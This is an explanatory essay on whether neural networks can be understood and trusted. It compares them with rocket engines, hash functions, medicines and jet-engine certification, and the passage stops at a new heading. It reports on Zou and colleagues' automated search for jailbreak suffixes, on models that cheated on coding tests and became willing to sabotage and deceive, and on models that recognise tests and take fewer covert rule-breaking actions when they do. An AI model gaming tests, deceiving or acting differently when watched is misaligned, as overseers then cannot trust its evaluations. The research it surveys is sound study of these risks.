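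One later explanation, proposed in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, is that the model's earlier safety training eroded. If so, it eroded selectively, because secure code and the computer security class did no comparable damage.

In June 2025, a team at OpenAI reported a more specific mechanism. Using sparse autoencoders, they found an internal feature that is active on text about morally dubious characters. The bad conduct appeared when they strengthened this feature and decreased when they weakened it. Training on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to restore normal behaviour. On this account, a model that learns to slip security holes into people's code is partly learning to act as a morally dubious character, so it also behaves badly when asked about unrelated subjects such as dinner parties.

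That explanation has already been useful. It implies that changing the apparent intention should prevent the damage. In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied models that had learned to cheat on programming tests and had also become more willing to sabotage and deceive. When the researchers told the models during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, the models kept cheating, but their other misconduct fell by 75–90%.

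These findings partly support both sides of the old thread. 1a3orn had urged safety researchers to study how models generalise from data, and Betley and colleagues did that without examining the model's internals. A commenter had replied that someone who wants to know how a car performs should drive it and also look under the bonnet, because there is so much more to look at inside. The feature that OpenAI found is a good example of what the commenter meant.

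### Why engineers could fix the F-1

Rocket engines have surprised their engineers too, and a fair comparison should include that. In the early 1960s, pressure waves in the combustion chamber sometimes destroyed the F-1 engine within a fraction of a second, and nobody had a theory good enough to prevent it. Engineers at Rocketdyne, which built the engine, tried different arrangements of the plate that sprays fuel into the chamber. To test each one, they set off a small bomb inside the running engine and measured how quickly the waves died away. After about 2,000 full-scale tests, they had a design in which the waves died away within a tenth of a second. The F-1 then flew on every Saturn V without a failure of this kind.

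This is the best case for 1a3orn's position. The engineers couldn't steer the burning gas or describe it in detail, so they changed the hardware until the gas burned steadily. But they had two advantages that chatbot developers mostly lack. The problem showed up in one quantity, pressure, which they could measure thousands of times a second. And a bomb disturbed the engine about as badly as anything in flight would, so a design that survived the bomb would probably survive everything else.

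Nobody has established a quantity that describes a chatbot's conduct the way pressure describes an engine. We can infer little about conduct from the loss. The rate of bad answers depends heavily on which questions people ask, and Betley's 20%, for example, dropped to 6% on a different set. Pressure readings in a chamber also depend on where the gauge is, but physics relates those readings to each other, whereas no theory relates a model's answers about dinner parties to its answers about medicine.

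One candidate for a coarse variable that describes a model's conduct is the "persona vector", a direction in the model's internal numbers that corresponds to a trait such as malice, flattery or making things up. In August 2025, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere published a way to find these vectors. They trained models on various flawed sets of examples and measured how far each model moved along each direction. The distance correlated strongly (0.76 to 0.97) with how much of the trait the model showed afterwards. The researchers could also use the directions to flag troublesome data before training. If results like these hold up across models and traits, developers will have the beginnings of a coarse variable for conduct. So far the evidence covers a few traits, which the researchers chose themselves, in two fairly small models.

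The other advantage, which is harder to replace, is that wind doesn't search for the weakest part of a wing. Regulators can therefore use records of real flights to set a standard gust that an airliner must withstand, which is 17 metres per second at sea level. Past averages and records are a good guide to air because next year's air will be much like last year's.

People choose the inputs to a chatbot, and some of them want it to fail. If a chatbot gives dangerous instructions in response to one prompt in a million, a million ordinary users who each type one prompt a day will see about one failure a day. But a hostile user who finds such a prompt can reuse it and share it. In July 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues automated the search for such prompts. Their program tried changes to a string of odd characters at the end of a forbidden request and kept the ones that made a refusal less likely.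 They developed the strings on models whose weights they had, and many of the strings also worked on commercial chatbots whose weights they had never seen.

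## Is a neural network like a cryptographic hash function?

Hash functions are a basic tool of cryptography, and they have to withstand people who know exactly how they work and search for inputs that cause trouble. Although anyone can read the rules of a good hash function, the only way to find its output for a given input is to follow them. Some people think neural networks are unpredictable in the same way.

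### Scrambling in public

The US government published SHA-256, one of the most widely used hash functions, in 2001. As Saltworks' *Hashing* explains, the function turns any input, whether one character or a terabyte, into 256 bits (zeros and ones), usually written as 64 characters. The same input always gives the same output, or "hash". A software company can publish a program's hash so that anyone who downloads the program can check that nobody has tampered with it.

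Here are the beginnings of two hashes:

- hello: 2cf24dba5fb0a30e…
- Hello: 185f8db32271fe25…

Computers store "h" and "H" as codes that differ in a single bit, but the full hashes differ in 125 of their 256 bits. Two random 256-bit strings would differ in 128 bits on average.

The rules that do this are short. SHA-256 takes in the input 512 bits at a time and mixes each block into eight 32-bit numbers, called A to H, over 64 rounds. Goncharov (2019), in *Using fuzzy bits and neural networks to partially invert few rounds*, sets out the steps of a round, which go roughly like this:

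1. Rotate the bits of E by 6, 11 and 25 places, and combine the three results with XOR, the rule for the staircase light.
2. Use each bit of E to choose between the matching bits of F and G.
3. Add the results of steps 1 and 2 to H, a constant, and a number that comes from the input. Call the total T.
4. Do something similar with A, B and C, using a majority vote instead of a choice.
5. Move every number along one place, so that A becomes B, B becomes C, and so on. Add T to the new E, and make the new A from T plus the result of step 4.

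No known method of finding an input with a given SHA-256 hash is much faster than trying inputs one after another, which would take about 2²⁵⁶ (10⁷⁷) tries. Finding a collision, any two inputs with the same hash, takes only about 2¹²⁸ tries, because each new input can match any earlier one.

Suppose someone keeps only the first 16 bits of each hash, which leaves 65,536 possible values. Finding an input that matches a given value takes about 65,536 tries on average, which a laptop can do in a moment. Finding a collision, meaning any two inputs that match each other, takes far fewer. With 300 inputs there are about 45,000 pairs, each with a 1 in 65,536 chance of matching, so the chance of at least one collision is about even.

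At full length, both searches are hopeless. The Bitcoin network calculates very roughly 10²¹ hashes a second, and finding a collision at that rate would take about ten billion years. Bitcoin also provides good evidence that nobody has a shortcut. Miners earn money by finding inputs whose hash begins with a long run of zeros, and they spend billions of dollars a year on electricity for machines that search only by guessing.

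This isn't a proof, though. Cryptographers once trusted an older function called MD5, but in 2004 Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues found collisions in it. In 2017, other researchers found one in its successor SHA-1.

### Two opposite lessons

People compare networks with hash functions mostly in online discussions, and they can draw opposite conclusions from the comparison. Someone who thinks networks are poorly understood can point out that we know every rule of SHA-256 and still can't predict a single hash without calculating it. So Hill may be right that we know exactly how deep learning works, even if that knowledge does little to help us predict what a network will do. The hash is a cleaner example than the double pendulum because we know its input exactly, whereas the pendulum's motion is hard to predict only because nobody can measure its starting position exactly.

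But someone who thinks networks are well understood can reply that cryptographers understand SHA-256 very well and can explain why each step is there. If a hash used only rotations and XOR, flipping a given input bit would always flip the same output bits, whatever the other bits were, and an attacker could work backwards by solving simultaneous equations. Addition helps prevent this because of carrying. In binary, adding 1 to 0110 changes one bit and gives 0111, while adding 1 to 0111 changes all four and gives 1000. The effect of each bit therefore depends on the others, and the rotations spread that effect across the whole number.

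The designers had a reason even for the constants, which they took from the cube roots of the first 64 prime numbers so that people could see they hadn't chosen them to create a secret weakness.

Both replies are correct but incomplete. People can know a hash function's rules, parts and algorithm and still be unable to predict its output. So it is a mistake to infer that we can predict networks because we know their arithmetic, or that we don't understand them because we can't predict them.

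The comparison with hash functions doesn't show whether neural networks are also understood but unpredictable. SHA-256's designers made it unpredictable on purpose, and they can explain how each step contributes to that. Nobody can give a similar account of the weights in a chatbot. Guest and colleagues could fairly add hash functions to their list of systems that experts understand but can't predict. They would still have to show that neural networks belong on the list.

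### Computational irreducibility

Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software entrepreneur, calls a process computationally irreducible if the only way to find out what it does is, in effect, to go through all its steps.

His favourite examples are rows of black and white cells, in which each row depends on the one above. Under rule 90, a cell becomes black if exactly one of its two neighbours in the row above was black. Starting from one black cell, this draws an elaborate pattern of nested triangles. Whenever the number of steps is a power of two, the row contains just two black cells, each that many places from the centre. This gives us a shortcut: we know what row 1,048,576 looks like without drawing the rows before it.

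Rule 30 changes one detail. A cell becomes black if exactly one of two things was true in the row above: its left neighbour was black, or at least one of the cell itself and its right neighbour was black. The column of cells below the starting point now looks random. Nobody has found a shortcut for computing it or proved that none exists. Wolfram has offered a prize since 2019 for settling the question.

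In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?*, Wolfram (2024) applied this idea to networks. He replaced the network with a grid in which each position follows one of two simple rules. Instead of training, a program repeatedly switched the rule at one random position and kept the change unless it made the result worse. This was enough to find grids that met various goals, such as producing a pattern that dies out after exactly 50 steps.

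Different runs found different solutions, most of them complicated. A person can meet the 50-step goal by putting a single cell of the second rule in the right place, but trial and error normally missed this solution. Wolfram compares the results to a wall that someone builds from whatever stones are lying around, where the only explanation for the wall's pattern is which stones were available.

He concludes that we can't expect a "general narrative explanation" of what a trained network does. He also thinks there is a trade-off between understanding and power, because a system we can understand can't use the irreducible processes that would make it powerful.

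I think this claim goes well beyond Wolfram's evidence. His judgment that his grids have no identifiable mechanism is based mostly on pictures. But the weights of the network that adds on a dial also looked like a mess until Nanda and colleagues worked out what to look for. That network is both accurate and understandable, so the trade-off doesn't hold everywhere, although it may still hold for chatbots. Wolfram also hasn't proved that any of his solutions are irreducible.

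Irreducibility also leaves room for a lot of prediction. Wolfram acknowledges that every irreducible system contains "pockets" of reducibility. In the Game of Life, another system of cells with simple rules, nobody can predict in general what a pattern will turn into. But a small shape called a glider moves one cell diagonally every four steps, so after 4,000 steps it will be 1,000 cells away if nothing gets in its way. Wolfram doubts that the pockets in networks will be the ones people care about. That worry is reasonable, but it is a much weaker claim than saying there is nothing to explain.

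His account also gives a reason for optimism. He says machine learning usually fails when the task is irreducible, and succeeds when many different programs would do "more or less the right thing". If so, the tasks that networks do well have some regularity to exploit.

### What a hash destroys and a network uses

A hash function is unpredictable because its designers made sure that similar inputs have unrelated outputs. The analogy would only work if something similar were true of neural networks, and this is where the comparison fails most clearly.

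A neural network is mostly unlike a cryptographic hash function. The blogger kripken (2026), replying to Guest and colleagues, gave a chatbot a scene from an imaginary fantasy novel in which a soldier shouts at a large man called Crevyzik to run. The chatbot summarised the scene correctly, although the name had surely never appeared in its training text. Kripken expects it would do just as well with any other invented name. Changing the name in the scene would change about half the bits of the scene's hash, but it should change the name in the chatbot's summary and leave the rest much the same.

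Even untrained networks don't necessarily scramble their inputs. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, analyzed how a very wide network with random weights processes two different inputs. If each unit replaces negative sums with zero, the network's internal numbers for the two inputs become more alike with each layer. By their formula, a correlation of 0.5 rises to 0.61 after one more layer and 0.68 after two.

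The result reverses if the designer subtracts about 0.4 from the output of every unit, so that the outputs average zero. The correlation then falls from 0.5 to 0.43 and then 0.36, and a deep enough network gives nearly unrelated outputs for different inputs. So a random network may behave like a hash or nearly the opposite, depending on a small design detail.

Small changes to a trained network's input sometimes change its output drastically. For example, adding one of the strings of odd characters that Zou and colleagues found can turn a refusal into a dangerous answer. But their search worked because they could measure whether they were getting closer to their goal. An attacker trying to invert SHA-256 can't do this, because a nearly correct input gives a completely different hash.

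### Why training can't find a hidden parity rule

Training also depends on hints of this kind. To see what happens without them, suppose the staircase light has 30 switches, only some of which are connected, and is on when an odd number of the connected switches are up. Computer scientists call such a rule a parity function. We train a network on many examples of switch positions and the state of the light, and it has to learn the rule.

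Someone who has identified all but one of the connected switches still can't predict the light better than a coin toss would, because the last switch reverses the answer half the time. Training works by small improvements, but here the network's predictions don't improve until it has learned almost the whole rule.

If each switch position and the state of the light are written as 1 or −1, the parity rule for a set S of connected switches is the product of their positions, p_S(x), apart from a possible change of sign. A small change to one of the network's weights changes its output for the positions x by some amount, g(x). With the usual squared error, S affects how training adjusts that weight only through the average of p_S(x)g(x) over the examples.

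Any two different parity rules agree on exactly half of all switch positions. This makes them behave like directions at right angles to each other, and a version of Pythagoras's theorem applies:

sum over all S of (average of p_S·g)² = average of g²

With n switches there are 2ⁿ possible sets S, so a typical one gets only 1/2ⁿ of the total. For 30 switches, the signal that identifies the connected switches is about 1/32,768 the size of g. An average over m examples has a random error of about 1/√m, so detecting the signal takes about a billion examples. For 100 switches, it would take about 10³⁰. Shai Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues published a more general version of this argument in 2017, together with experiments in which training failed.

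The rule itself is easy. A person can build a network that computes it, and an ordinary program can work out which of 100 switches are connected from little more than 100 examples by solving simultaneous equations. Networks can also learn the rule if only two or three switches are connected, or if the examples give the running result after each switch. Training fails when the rule involves many switches and finding only some of them doesn't improve the network's score.

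Hash functions are worse still, because their inputs and outputs are whole bits. As Goncharov explains, a small change to a network's weights will either leave its guess at the input unchanged or make the resulting hash jump. He tried to fix this with "fuzzy" bits, which can take any value between 0 and 1. For example, the XOR of a and b becomes:

a(1 − b) + (1 − a)b

A logical operation can be extended to change smoothly between 0 and 1 while still giving the usual answers at both ends. But when a program applies the extended operation repeatedly to fuzzy bits, which have values between 0 and 1, the results quickly approach one half and stop carrying information. When SHA-1 was cut from 80 rounds to 20, changing one input bit from 0 to 0.000000000001 turned an output bit into 0.5. Goncharov's method was so inaccurate beyond a few rounds that he doesn't regard it as an attack.

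These results give some reason to think that the procedures training finds in a network are not very hash-like. Training can only find procedures that are useful when they are partly in place. But people may still be unable to understand them. For example, a network that learned ten million rules of thumb, each slightly improving its answers, would be easy to train but very hard to explain.

### A network that contained a hash

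People can also put a hash function into a network on purpose. The trading firm Jane Street did this for a puzzle. It published the network with all its weights and asked people to find out what the network did. The network output 0 for almost any text, including the example "vegetable dog".

A university student called Alex noticed that all the weights were whole numbers, so a person must have designed them. Then he worked out the last two layers. They compare 16 numbers from the earlier layers with 16 stored ones, using this formula for each pair, where v is the calculated number, x is the stored one, and R replaces negative values with zero:

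R(v − x − 1) − 2R(v − x) + R(v − x + 1)

If v equals x, this is 0 − 0 + 1 = 1. If v equals x + 1, it is 0 − 2 + 2 = 0, and every other whole number also gives 0. The network outputs something other than 0 only if all 16 numbers match.

Alex still had to find an input that would produce the match. He translated the network into a huge set of constraints and gave it to a constraint solver. He reduced two million units to 75,000 by merging those that only passed a number along, but the solver did not finish. With further tricks he got the problem down to 20,000 variables and then got stuck.

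He made progress by thinking about the designer instead. A fair puzzle had to have a solution, and the designer had evidently included something that brute computation couldn't undo, which suggested a hash function. The pattern of layer widths repeated 32 times, which also fitted. He gave the network some text, hashed the same text with several common functions, and found that the MD5 hash matched the 16 numbers.

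Alex then matched the network's units to the variables in MD5 and found a bug that the designers hadn't known about. For inputs longer than 32 characters, the network stored the length incorrectly and calculated the wrong hash.

By then he knew the rules, the parts and the algorithm, and could diagnose a fault that the network's makers had missed. Few people have ever understood a neural network so well. But he still couldn't say which input would produce a match, because nobody knows a practical way to invert MD5, even though people can find collisions in it. He solved the puzzle only because the designers had hinted that the answer was two English words with a space between them. A list of 10,000 common words allows 100 million pairs, which a computer can check quickly. That list was too short, but a longer one contained both words.

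Someone can therefore know exactly how a network works without knowing when it will do something unusual. If the network had been a chatbot and the rare output a harmful action, Alex could have found the mechanism that triggers the action without finding an input that sets it off. He could still have used his understanding to prevent the action, by removing that mechanism.

The puzzle is less informative about trained networks. Alex relied on whole-number weights, repeated blocks and a guess about the designer's intentions, none of which are available in a trained network. On the other hand, training would probably never have produced MD5. Someone can still add hidden behaviour after training, and Dunbar and Aaronson note a theoretical result that, in the worst case, someone can disguise a network cryptographically so that no feasible inspection reveals its hidden behaviour.

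### Collisions between networks

Benedetti, Bogdanov and colleagues (2026), in *Are Neural Networks Collision Resistant?*, ask whether a network can itself serve as a hash function. They keep the training examples fixed and treat the weights, rather than the examples, as the input. The output is the list of labels that the network gives to the examples. A collision is two different sets of weights that produce the same list of labels.

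The two staircase networks are a collision in this sense, since they agree on all four rows of the XOR table. Collisions are trivial to find in ordinary networks. For example, doubling the incoming weights and the constant of a unit in the counting network, then halving its outgoing weight, gives a new network that behaves exactly like the old one.

Benedetti and colleagues therefore chose an unusual one-layer network. Its weights are all 1 or −1, and its output switches back and forth as the weighted sum grows, whereas an ordinary two-class unit switches only once. With one of their settings, sums of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 give the labels 1, −1 and 1. They also used an error-correcting code to keep the permitted sets of weights far apart, because two nearly identical sets might otherwise collide too easily.

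For random examples, their calculations indicate that collisions exist but that, within a group of collisions, certain distances from one to another never occur. Mathematicians have proved that a gap like this defeats a large class of search methods whose answer changes only slightly when the problem changes slightly. Benedetti and colleagues conjecture that no efficient method finds collisions. In their experiments, the best method they tried stopped finding them when there were more than about 15 examples for every 100 weights, well below the 90 or so at which the gap is predicted to appear.

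The evidence is suggestive, but MD5 also looked safe until someone found a better attack. The result covers only this simple design, and the researchers leave more complex networks to future work.

Inverting this kind of hash means finding weights that give the required labels, which is what training does. Benedetti and colleagues list inversion as at least as hard as finding collisions, so if their network resists collisions, nobody will be able to train it to match arbitrary labels either. People have managed to train the networks they use, which is another sign that those networks aren't like hash functions in this respect.

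### Does every surprising behaviour have a reason?

None of this settles whether the procedures inside trained networks have explanations. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on AI safety theory, has proposed a relevant mathematical conjecture.

It starts from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's idea that when a mathematical fact looks far too unlikely to be true by chance, something must explain it. For example, nobody has proved that the digits of π are equally common in the long run, but if 11% of them turned out to be threes, mathematicians would be sure there was a reason.

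Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this into a claim about reversible circuits. These pass a string of bits through many small gates, each of which replaces three bits with three others in a way that can be undone. A random reversible circuit scrambles its input thoroughly, much as a hash does, but without losing information.

Take a circuit that works on 3n bits. The coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. If n is 10, there are 2²⁰, or about a million, inputs that end in ten zeros. For a random scrambling, each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that also ends in ten zeros, so we would expect about 1,024 cases. The chance of having none is:

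(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ)

For n = 10 this is about 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵. Some circuits do have the property, and the simplest one just flips every bit, so that zeros at the end always become ones. The conjecture is that there is always a reason like this. More exactly, it states that a fast checking program exists that takes in a circuit and a short piece of advice, such that:

- for every circuit with the property, some advice makes the program accept
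- for 99% of random circuits, no advice makes it accept

The program doesn't need a strict proof, because it may be wrong about some circuits. If the 99% became 100%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, a famous statement that most computer scientists believe is false. (The choice of 99% may not matter much. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* proves that, under an extra assumption, a slightly weaker version implies much stronger ones.)

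Testing can't replace the advice when n is large. If n is 100, finding a single exception in a typical circuit would take about 2¹⁰⁰ tries. But some differences that are impractical to find by testing are easy to see in a circuit's structure. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), an earlier paper from the same group, considers circuits that output 1 with a probability of either 2⁻²⁵⁶ or 2⁻⁵¹². Telling these apart by testing would take about 2²⁵⁶ tries. If one circuit outputs 1 only when 256 separate input bits are all 1, and the other needs 512, anyone can see the difference by reading the two designs.

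Some oddities happen by chance. Hilton, a researcher at the Center, points out that someone who checks about a thousand possibilities, each with a 1% chance, should expect about ten to occur. But for n = 100, the number of circuits of the size the Center suggests has at most about 11 million digits, while the odds against the coincidence about zeros for a random scrambling have about 5 × 10²⁹ digits. If the circuits scramble as well as people believe, there are far too few of them for even one to have the property by luck.

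The conjecture is compatible with much of what Wolfram says. *Incompressibility and spectral gaps of random circuits* (2024) proves that a random reversible circuit almost certainly can't be replaced by a far shorter one, which is close to what he means by irreducible. There may be no shortcut for calculating what such a circuit does to a particular input, but the conjecture requires only that a short explanation exists when a circuit does something extremely surprising overall.

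The Center cares about this because a trained network that predicts text well is also doing something extremely surprising compared with a random network. Dunbar and Aaronson write that if the conjecture is true and someone finds an accurate checking program, this would be evidence that rare behaviours leave a detectable structure, which would make interpretability feasible. If the conjecture is false, they write, that would be evidence that inscrutable circuits can be common, and we should expect to find them in AI systems. The Center says that a refutation might make it lose faith that networks are explainable and change its research direction.

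Even if the conjecture is true, people may not be able to find the advice whose existence it guarantees. The explanations also don't have to make sense to people, since the Center wants to use them in calculations, such as estimates of how often a model will fail. And a result about random circuits may not carry over to trained networks. Dunbar and Aaronson suggest testing the idea on random networks whose outputs average zero, which are closer to trained networks than random circuits are.

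People can sometimes predict the average behaviour of even a random network without running it. According to Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, the group has a method that estimates a simple network's average output from its weights. For typical random weights, this takes less computation than running the network on enough samples to estimate the average.

Trained networks are harder, because their weights contain structure that the method must account for. The researcher who wrote the article says that the group doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of accounting for it. He also accepts that analysing finished weights would be hopeless in the worst case, where someone has disguised them cryptographically. The group therefore plans to watch a network during training and record each piece of structure as it forms.

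## Can a machine be trusted without being understood?

People rely on many things that nobody can fully explain. Doctors have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder since the mid-twentieth century, and they still aren't sure how it works. Explanations of how chatbots work may be a long way off, so it matters whether people can have assurance without them, meaning justified confidence that specified failures won't occur.

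### Medicines and trials

People often compare AI to medicines. Scherer (2017), in *On AI, Prescription Drugs, and Managing the Risks*, described both as things people use without fully understanding them. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London cited medicines to argue that hospitals shouldn't reject a diagnostic network just because nobody can explain it.

London accepts that bridge engineers can justify their decisions from theory, because they know nearly all the causes that matter. Doctors usually don't know that much, so he thinks they do better to trust tests of what works. Theories have misled them badly. To treat breast cancer, for example, surgeons long preferred to remove the whole breast and the muscle beneath it, on the theory that removing more tissue made the cancer less likely to return. Trials eventually showed that this was false.

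A randomised trial can test whether a drug works even if nobody knows how it works. Researchers choose half the patients by lot to receive the drug, and give the rest a dummy pill. With enough patients, the two groups will be alike in nearly everything else, including things nobody thought to measure, so a large difference in how they fare probably comes from the drug. London wants hospitals to treat neural networks similarly, using a network only for specific tasks on which it has proved accurate, comparing it with existing care in trials, and continuing to check it afterwards.

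Maya Krishnan's "Against Interpretability" (2020) asks what an explanation would add once an algorithm has been shown to be reliable. People want to interpret an algorithm for some further purpose, such as deciding whether to believe its output or checking that it doesn't discriminate, and she argues that they can often do this in another way. For instance, an auditor can test whether a bank's algorithm treats women unfairly by comparing its decisions about men and women with the same finances. Krishnan also complains that "interpretable" has no clear meaning, as *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) had before her.

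A well-known counterexample comes from Rich Caruana and colleagues, who studied models that predict which pneumonia patients will die. The models rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than others. Asthma patients in the hospital records did die less often, because doctors had sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the models to decide whom to send home would have put patients with asthma in danger.

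London replies that the prediction was correct for patients who get the usual care, and that the mistake would be to use it for a different decision. This is right, but the researchers noticed the danger because they had also trained a readable model, in which they could see the rule about asthma. Testing a network on more records from the same hospitals would only have confirmed that it was accurate. Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, thinks opacity matters to the extent that it stops people from knowing whether a model will generalise, or stops clinicians from making good decisions with machines.

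One response is to avoid opaque models. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin discusses COMPAS, a commercial score that some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Three short rules about age, sex and previous offences predict rearrest about as well. If a readable model does equally well, a court has little reason to accept an opaque one. But this doesn't help with chatbots, because nobody has found a few short rules that can produce a conversation.

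### What a clean record can rule out

Trials reveal much more about common effects than rare ones. If a side effect strikes each patient with probability p, the chance that a trial of n patients contains no case of it is:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

If a drug causes liver failure in a fraction p of patients, the chance of seeing no cases among n patients falls to 5% when np is about 3. So if 3,000 patients take a drug and none has liver failure, researchers can be 95% confident only that the risk is below about 1 in 1,000. If ten million people then take the drug, as many as 10,000 of them could still have liver failure. Regulators therefore keep collecting reports of side effects after they approve a drug, and manufacturers sometimes withdraw one. Merck withdrew the painkiller rofecoxib in 2004, after five years on the market, when a longer trial found that it roughly doubled the risk of heart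 attacks and strokes.

The same arithmetic applies to chatbots. A million test conversations without a disaster could still occur with a disaster rate of three in a million, which would mean 300 disasters a day in a service with 100 million daily conversations. *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases?* quotes the safety researcher Joshua Clymer on failures that are too rare to appear in evaluations but common enough to occur in use.

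That calculation also assumes that the test conversations are a fair sample of the real ones. A fair sample is easier to get for a network that only reads eye scans than for a chatbot that people can ask to do almost anything. London's argument is strong for the eye-scan network, but he defends only specific, tested uses, so it gives little support for trusting a general-purpose chatbot.

### Space probes, reactors and attackers

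Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that an AI much more capable than humans, built with anything like present methods, would probably kill everyone. They compare controlling such an AI to work on space probes, nuclear reactors and computer security, which is difficult even for engineers who understand their machines well.

Engineers can't repair a probe after launch, and they may not be able to correct a mistake. In 1982, NASA sent a routine update to its Viking 1 lander on Mars. The update overwrote the data that the lander used to point its antenna at Earth, and nobody could contact it again.

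A reactor's power can rise too fast for operators to respond. Each atom that splits releases neutrons, which split more atoms. If each generation of neutrons is 0.1% larger than the last, the power doubles in about 693 generations. About 0.65% of the neutrons from uranium-235 emerge late, some by many seconds, which stretches the average generation to roughly a tenth of a second. The power then takes over a minute to double, so operators have time to respond.

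If each generation of neutrons is more than about 0.65% larger than the last, however, the reaction no longer depends on the late neutrons. A generation may then last a ten-thousandth of a second, and the power can double far faster than any operator can act. The reactor at Chernobyl passed this threshold in 1986 and exploded within seconds, although physicists had understood chain reactions for over forty years.

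In computer security, attackers search for a case the designers overlooked, as Zou and colleagues did with chatbots. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superhuman AI would combine all these difficulties. It might be impossible to recall, it might gain abilities quickly, and it might look for weaknesses in whatever its makers built to contain it.

They also think its makers would understand it far less well than engineers understand a reactor. On If Anyone Builds It, the website for their book, they guess that interpretability is between 1/50 and 1/5,000 as far along as it needs to be. One of the best results they had seen by the end of 2024 came from the research lab Transluce, which studied why a small language model said 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. Some of the most active units had previously responded to dates, the September 11 attacks and Bible verses, where 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the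 researchers suppressed the units for dates and verses, the model got the answer right. Yudkowsky praised the work but points out that the same repair would have been trivial in a five-line program.

The most important reply concerns how much people can learn before the dangerous moment. Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI, agreed in 2022 that people have to succeed on the first attempt with an AI that could take over. But he disagreed that they can't learn from experiments and failures before then. (1a3orn's argument about training is another reply, since it implies that people have some control even without understanding.)

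OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case that partly supports each side. During limited internal use, a model designed for long tasks failed in new ways that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring and restored limited access. Christiano could cite this as an example of people learning from failures that did acceptably little harm. Yudkowsky and Soares could respond that the existing tests missed these failures and that nobody can count on the next ones being as mild.

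The comparisons show how hard it would be to control an AI that worked against its makers, but not that an AI would do so. Much of the disagreement about the conclusion drawn from them is over whether it would.

### How an aircraft engine gets its certificate

London's doctors rely on tests, while Yudkowsky and Soares want much more understanding. Makers of jet engines need both. Under American rules, the manufacturer first states the engine's limits, such as its maximum speeds and temperatures, and the certificate covers only use within them. The tests include the following:

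- The manufacturer runs an engine for 150 hours, much of it at or near the limits, then takes it apart and inspects it.
- It spins the rotors for five minutes at up to 120% of their maximum permitted speed. The stress grows with the square of the speed, so this adds 44%.
- It breaks off a fan blade at full speed, usually with a small explosive charge. The casing must hold the debris, and the engine must not catch fire or come off its mountings.
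- It fires dead birds into the intake. After a hit by several medium-sized birds, the engine must still produce at least 75% of its thrust. After one large bird, it only has to shut down safely.

The rules also require hazardous failures, such as a disc bursting out through the casing, to be rarer than about one in ten million hours of flight. Nobody could show this just by running engines, because by the calculation for drug trials it would take 30 million hours without a failure, or about 3,400 years on one engine. Engineers therefore combine the known failure rates of parts with an analysis of what each failure would cause. They can't sensibly estimate a failure rate for some parts, including discs, so they calculate how cracks grow in the metal, and airlines replace the disc after a fixed number of flights, even if it looks undamaged. Assurance for engines therefore depends partly on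 understanding them.

Engines are still checked after they enter service. In April 2018, a fan blade with a hidden crack broke off on a Southwest Airlines flight. Debris smashed a window and a passenger died. The Federal Aviation Administration then ordered airlines to inspect similar blades with ultrasound.

This system relies on at least three assumptions:

- The tests resemble real use.
- The machine can fail in only a limited number of ways.
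- The machine doesn't behave differently because someone is testing it.

The first assumption sometimes fails even for engines. In January 2009, an Airbus hit a flock of Canada geese just after leaving New York. The geese weighed around twice as much as the largest bird in the engine's certification tests, and both engines lost nearly all their thrust. The second assumption still held. Pilots train for a loss of thrust, and the crew landed on the Hudson River with everyone alive. Engines fail in known ways, such as losing power, burning or throwing out fragments, but nobody has a comparable list for chatbots.

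### Good behaviour on the test bench

The third assumption has failed for a car engine, though it may seem too obvious to state. In September 2015, American regulators announced that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests. In such a test, a car runs on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds while nobody turns the steering wheel. When the software detected signs like these, it switched on the full pollution controls. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides.

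Volkswagen's engineers programmed the engines to run cleaner during emissions tests. A neural network could learn to respond to signs of a test without anyone intending it, because training reinforces whatever behavior scores well. Someone who regards networks as ordinary machines can blame the Volkswagen case on fraud, but can't assume that an honestly built network will behave the same way in tests and in use.

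Networks do learn to recognise tests. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, reported on an experimental training run. Over the run, the rate at which the model's written reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. When the researchers edited the reasoning to say that the situation was a test, the model took fewer covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. So recognising a test affected the model's behaviour, at least in these artificial situations.

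The 20.6% comes from one run and one set of tests. It counts only what the model wrote, so it would miss any recognition the model didn't put into words. Some of the tests may have been unrealistic enough for a person to notice too.

Later results suggest that the problem has not gone away. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that same month, voiced a suspicion of being tested in about 13% of conversations in one automated assessment. When its researchers suppressed internal features connected with recognising tests, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Apollo had seen so much test recognition in an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that it didn't think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. (These figures come from different tests and can't be compared with the earlier 20.6%.)

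Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference in Volkswagen's cars by measuring their exhaust on real roads. Developers can similarly compare a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in real use, but the West Virginia team knew which gas to measure, while developers may not know which behaviour to look for. Anthropic's experiment suggests that researchers could also use even partial knowledge of a network's internals to check whether its good behaviour depends on recognising the test.

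### Safety cases in place of full understanding

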